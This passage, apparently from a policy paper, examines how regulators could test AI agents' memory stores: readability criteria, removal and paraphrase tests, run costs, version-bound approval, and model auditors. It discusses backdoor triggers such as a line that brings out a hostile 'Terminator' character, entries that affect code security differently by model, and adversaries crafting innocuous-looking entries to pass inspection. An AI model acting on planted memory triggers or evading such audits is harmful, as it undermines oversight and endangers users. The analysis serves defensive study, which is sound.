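Even that case requires more than readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a system interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it generates its outputs. They also write that the program gives stored sentences their roles by specifying how the language model processes them. A rule based on this account would have to name the language model.

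### Four criteria for "inspectable"

A rule could set any of the following inspectability criteria, each of which adds a condition to the one above it.

| Criterion | What it catches | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text: a person can read every entry | Openly harmful instructions, private facts, gibberish | Effects that the words don't reveal |
| Forecast: a person can predict from the text what a named model will do | Entries she can't make a prediction about, and known quirks of that model | Confident predictions that are wrong |
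| Measurement: tests on the named model match the forecast | Hidden associations that the test queries bring out | Rare triggers, untested combinations, and harm that everyone foresaw |
| Version-bound approval: it covers one store with one model version and lapses when the model changes | Effects that appear after an upgrade | Changes to the tools or software around the model, unless the rule names them |

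Suppose a programming agent's memory contains three entries: "Copy customers' passwords into the log file", "Only report high-severity issues" and "The client is a bank in Tibet".

Anyone reading the store would object to the line about passwords. The other two lines look like ordinary working notes, and a rule that requires only readable text would allow them.

To meet the forecast criterion, the auditor has to find out which model is in use. If it is Claude Opus 5, she can look up Anthropic's warning that this model may take "only report high-severity issues" literally and leave out more than the team wants. She would probably predict that the line about the bank has no effect on code quality. That might be right for most models, but CrowdStrike's results suggest it could be wrong for DeepSeek-R1. She would still meet the criterion, because it only requires her to make a prediction.

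Measurement would reveal the error about the bank, provided somebody checks the agent's code for security holes. But the line about passwords would still pass, because the auditor predicts that the agent will copy passwords into the log, and the agent does so. A predictable effect can still be harmful, so the rule also needs a standard for which effects are acceptable.

The measurement criterion can also be too strict. If a stored number made an agent slightly more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, the forecast would be wrong but nobody would be harmed. A sensible rule would list the behaviours that matter, such as leaking personal data or spending money without permission, and state how large an error is acceptable for each.

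Approval that expires when the model is upgraded does little good unless renewal includes a test that the new model could fail. An auditor who only rereads the file will see the same sentences and reach the same verdict.

### Removal, paraphrase and forecast tests

To measure an entry's effect, the auditor runs the agent on a set of queries with the entry in its memory, then runs the same queries without it, keeping everything else unchanged. She estimates the effect rate as the difference in how often a behaviour occurs.

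Investigators of hiring discrimination use a similar method when they send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare interpretable AI to the way the law detects discrimination in hiring by asking people to explain what they did. Paired CVs are useful when the explanation an employer gives isn't the real reason. An auditor reading an agent's memory store could face the same problem, because the stored text may not show why the agent acted as it did.

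To test the line about the Tibetan bank, she might choose 25 programming tasks and run each one 20 times with the entry and 20 times without it. If 140 of the 500 programs written with the entry have serious flaws, compared with 100 of the 500 written without it, the estimated effect is +8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for those 25 tasks runs from about +3 to +13. If she ran only one task and found 6 flawed programs out of 20 with the entry and 4 out of 20 without it, she would learn almost nothing, because the interval would extend about 27 points on either side of the 10-point estimate.

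Removing entries one at a time can miss an effect completely if two entries do the same work. Take a store that contains both "The user is vegetarian" and "The user never eats meat". When the auditor removes either line, the other still keeps meat out of the recipes, so each line seems to do nothing. To find the joint effect, she has to remove both. In general, she can measure how two entries interact by calculating

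I = p(both) − p(only the first) − p(only the second) + p(neither)

where p is the probability of the behaviour, here suggesting a meat dish. If that probability is 0.6 with neither entry and zero with one or both, I is 0.6. A value of zero would mean that the effects of the two entries simply add up.

The next step is to paraphrase the entries that turned out to have an effect. If rewording removes most of an unwanted effect, the developer can store a reworded version and test that. If the effect remains, as it probably would with "The current year is 1984", the developer may have to delete the entry or use another model.

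The forecast test compares an auditor's predictions with the measurements. The auditor reads the stored entry and a set of new queries, records the effect she expects the entry to have on each, and submits her answers before anyone runs the model. A related idea in research on explanations of AI systems is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps a person predict what a system would do with inputs she hasn't seen. Here the stored entry takes the place of the explanation.

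The average distance between her forecasts and the measured effects can be a misleading score, because most entries do not affect most queries. Suppose an entry changes the agent's behaviour by 50 points on 2 queries out of 25 and has no effect on the rest. Someone who wrote "no effect" 25 times would be off by only 4 points on average, despite missing both effects. The inspector should therefore report the score on the affected queries separately, and check whether reading the entry helped her do better than someone who always writes "no effect".

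The auditor can also forecast only the behaviours she thinks to ask about. Nobody would list "describes a plan to kill people" when testing a note that sets a detective story in 1984. Graders could find such surprises by comparing answers from the two conditions, without knowing which is which, and describing any differences they notice. This takes more work, but nobody has to guess the problem beforehand.

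Who chooses the queries matters for the same reason. An auditor testing "The user is vegetarian" will naturally ask about food. If the entry has an odd effect on advice about medicine or travel, she is more likely to find it by testing a random sample of the user's real queries.

She could also look for problems deliberately by adapting the search that Pulipaka and colleagues used to find samples that made models fail. She would keep the store fixed and vary only the query.

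### What the tests cost

Suppose an agent's memory has 200 entries and the auditor tests each one with 25 queries, in both conditions, 20 times each:

200 × 25 × 2 × 20 = 200,000 runs

For one model, the runs would cost $2,000 at an assumed price of one cent each. If each run lasted five minutes, doing them one after another would take nearly two years, though a developer could do many at once.

The auditor can avoid almost half of these runs, bringing the total down to 100,500, by using the same 25 queries for every entry, because she then needs to test the intact store only once. But the same queries are unlikely to suit both an entry about diet and one about invoices, and using separate queries for each entry brings back most of the runs she avoided.

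Neither figure includes tests of combinations. Two hundred entries form 19,900 pairs, and even with shared queries, testing every pair by removing both entries would take another 9.95 million runs. The same entries form more than 1.3 million groups of three, so testing every combination is impractical even for a modest memory store.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If the auditor tests each of 200 entries on each of 25 queries, she makes 5,000 comparisons. If no entry had any effect and she used the usual 5% threshold, up to about 250 comparisons could look significant by chance. She would have to use a stricter threshold, which needs more runs, or repeat the suspicious cases.

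Testing the entries in blocks first would take fewer runs. If she divides the 200 entries into ten blocks of 20 and removes one block at a time, she needs only 5,500 runs, including those with the intact store. If removing one block has an effect, testing its 20 entries individually takes another 10,000 runs. This method could miss effects that cancel out within a block, or entries that have the same effect as entries in another block, but it would be practical for a developer to use at every upgrade.

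For serious failures, the auditor may care less about the size of an effect than about whether a failure ever happens. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.01. So after 300 runs without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, assuming the runs are independent and the queries are a random sample of those the agent will receive.

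An agent that passes this test with 300 clean runs could still fail on almost 1% of tasks, or almost ten times a day if it does 1,000 tasks a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The bound also applies only to the kinds of query sampled. If the agent leaks a password only when a customer writes in Finnish, and the sample contains no Finnish, the clean runs give no information about that leak.

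New queries are better than repeated ones for finding out whether a behaviour exists, though repetition is useful for estimating the size of an effect. Five hundred clean runs made up of 25 queries repeated 20 times test only 25 situations, so they are weaker evidence than 300 clean runs that each use a different query. If none of the 25 queries sets off the behaviour, the same calculation shows that up to about 11% of the queries users ask might still do so.

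All this assumes that a test run is safe and resembles real use. Pulipaka and colleagues tested chat assistants and left for later work the study of agents that use tools or plan over several steps. Before anyone can test an agent that sends emails or moves money, someone has to build realistic stand-ins for the mail server and the bank.

### What makes the approval lapse

An approval that lapses with every model upgrade is practical if upgrades come every few months. But the memory store may change several times a day. If each new entry cancelled the approval, an agent that regularly adds to its memory would never stay approved for long.

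One possible solution is to let developers clear some changes in advance, as both the AI Act and the draft treaty do. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body set up by the treaty would approve a set of small changes that a developer could make during a training run. A memory rule might approve kinds of entry in advance, so that an agent could save dietary preferences or client names without an inspection each time.

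Approving kinds of entries in advance saves most of the work, but it again assumes that entries with similar content have similar effects. Somebody has to sort the entries into kinds, and the obvious way is to read them. "The client is a bank in Tibet" and "The client is a bank in Norway" would then go into the same approved category, although DeepSeek-R1 might treat them differently. The developer could reduce the risk by testing a random sample of new entries every week and stopping automatic approval if any had unexpected effects.

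The rule must also define a model version, and for inspecting memory, any change to the weights should count as a new one. A product name isn't precise enough, because a small amount of further training can change how a model responds to a single word without changing the name. The cut-offs in the draft treaty don't help, because they measure the size of a training run. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a developer could train a model with 7 billion weights on about 240 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations. The experiments that planted hidden triggers in models used a tiny fraction of that data.

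Other parts of the input also affect how a model uses its memory. In Hannoon and colleagues' tests, sorting the same entries under headings changed how often models leaked personal details. An approval should therefore record the system prompt, the layout of the memory, the method that selects entries and the tools the agent can use. If any change to these cancelled the approval, small software updates would cause constant retesting, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a full test and which need only a short one.

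### Another model as the auditor

A popular assistant has too many memory stores for people to read, so developers will want a model to inspect them. This would be much cheaper, but the auditing model would interpret the stores through its own learned associations.

An inspecting model that predicts the agent's behaviour from what it would do itself can do worse than an uninformed guess. Its forecast misses by the whole gap between the two models, whereas a guess at the midpoint would miss by only half of it. GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the leakiest Qwen model's leak rate by 87 points this way. An inspecting model with good test data about the agent's model could do much better, but mostly because of the data.

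Having the agent's own model inspect the store removes this gap, but the store then becomes part of the auditor's input, so a trigger in it can affect the inspection. If the Terminator model reads "The current year is 1984" while checking a file, the line it should flag may also bring out the hostile character, which then gives the verdict. An ordinary model would keep its usual character but find nothing wrong with the file.

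A panel of different models would catch more dangerous entries than a single model would, but how many more depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of the dangerous entries. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of those entries. If the models were trained on much the same web pages and have the same blind spots, that figure could be close to 20%. A developer can't assume independence just because the models come from different companies.

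Models seem more useful for testing memory entries than for judging their text. A helper model could write varied queries, produce paraphrases, and compare answers with and without an entry. The answers would come from the agent's own model, so the helper wouldn't have to guess how that model reads the entry. The helper's own associations could still distort its grading, so people would need to check a sample. The judge in PersistBench, for example, was accurate enough to find large differences between models but not to certify that a memory store is safe.

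### The case for keeping plain readability

A store of 200 entries at 15 words each is 3,000 words long, which an auditor can read in about 15 minutes. She will notice a stored password, an instruction to send files to a stranger or a false statement about the user. The problems with forecasting don't make these harder to see, and for many personal assistants the remaining risk may not justify thousands of test runs.

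Readable memory also helps once something has gone wrong. If an agent starts behaving oddly, a developer can look through its recent notes for a likely cause, delete the suspect note and run the agent again. The developer doesn't need to understand why the note had its effect, because the next prompt won't contain it. The limits of what reading can reveal are therefore a poor reason to let agents store their memories in a form that nobody can read.

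The argument for behavioural tests could also apply to system prompts, emails and web pages, which all affect models through learned associations, yet nobody proposes to test every email an agent opens. Memory differs in that an entry can return in every session and the agent may have written it. But a developer's system prompt also returns in every session, and most users happily rely on one that nobody outside the company has tested. For low-risk assistants, it seems reasonable to require only that memory be readable and that users can delete entries.

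### Why an exemption needs more than readability

A rule can require memory to be readable without exempting readable memory from other checks. An inspector who reads a memory can't always find out what it will do, because two models may respond differently to the same text, and the inspector can't tell from the text when that is happening. The argument for an exemption assumes that reading is enough, since it would let a regulator relax its controls on a change only if an inspector can find out what the change will do.

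If the step works for nearly all entries, it may be good enough for an assistant that suggests recipes, since rules always tolerate some error. It is less adequate for an agent that could do serious damage, because the rare exceptions are the main reason for inspecting the agent. It is least adequate when someone is trying to get past the inspection, since they will choose entries that look harmless.

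An exemption for memory would also change what developers do. If further training needed approval and changes to memory didn't, a company could avoid the delay by putting the same lesson into notes. The notes might affect the agent's work nearly as much, and the company would have an incentive to keep adding to the part of the system that the regulator checks least.

Reversibility might be a better reason for leniency, because a developer can delete one memory entry from the prompt and keep everything else. A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can also reverse training exactly, but switching back to them undoes the whole round. Neither kind of reversal recovers an email the agent has already sent or money it has already paid. A rule that relied on reversibility would therefore have to limit what the agent can do before anyone notices a problem, for example by requiring a person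 to approve large payments whatever the agent's memory contains.
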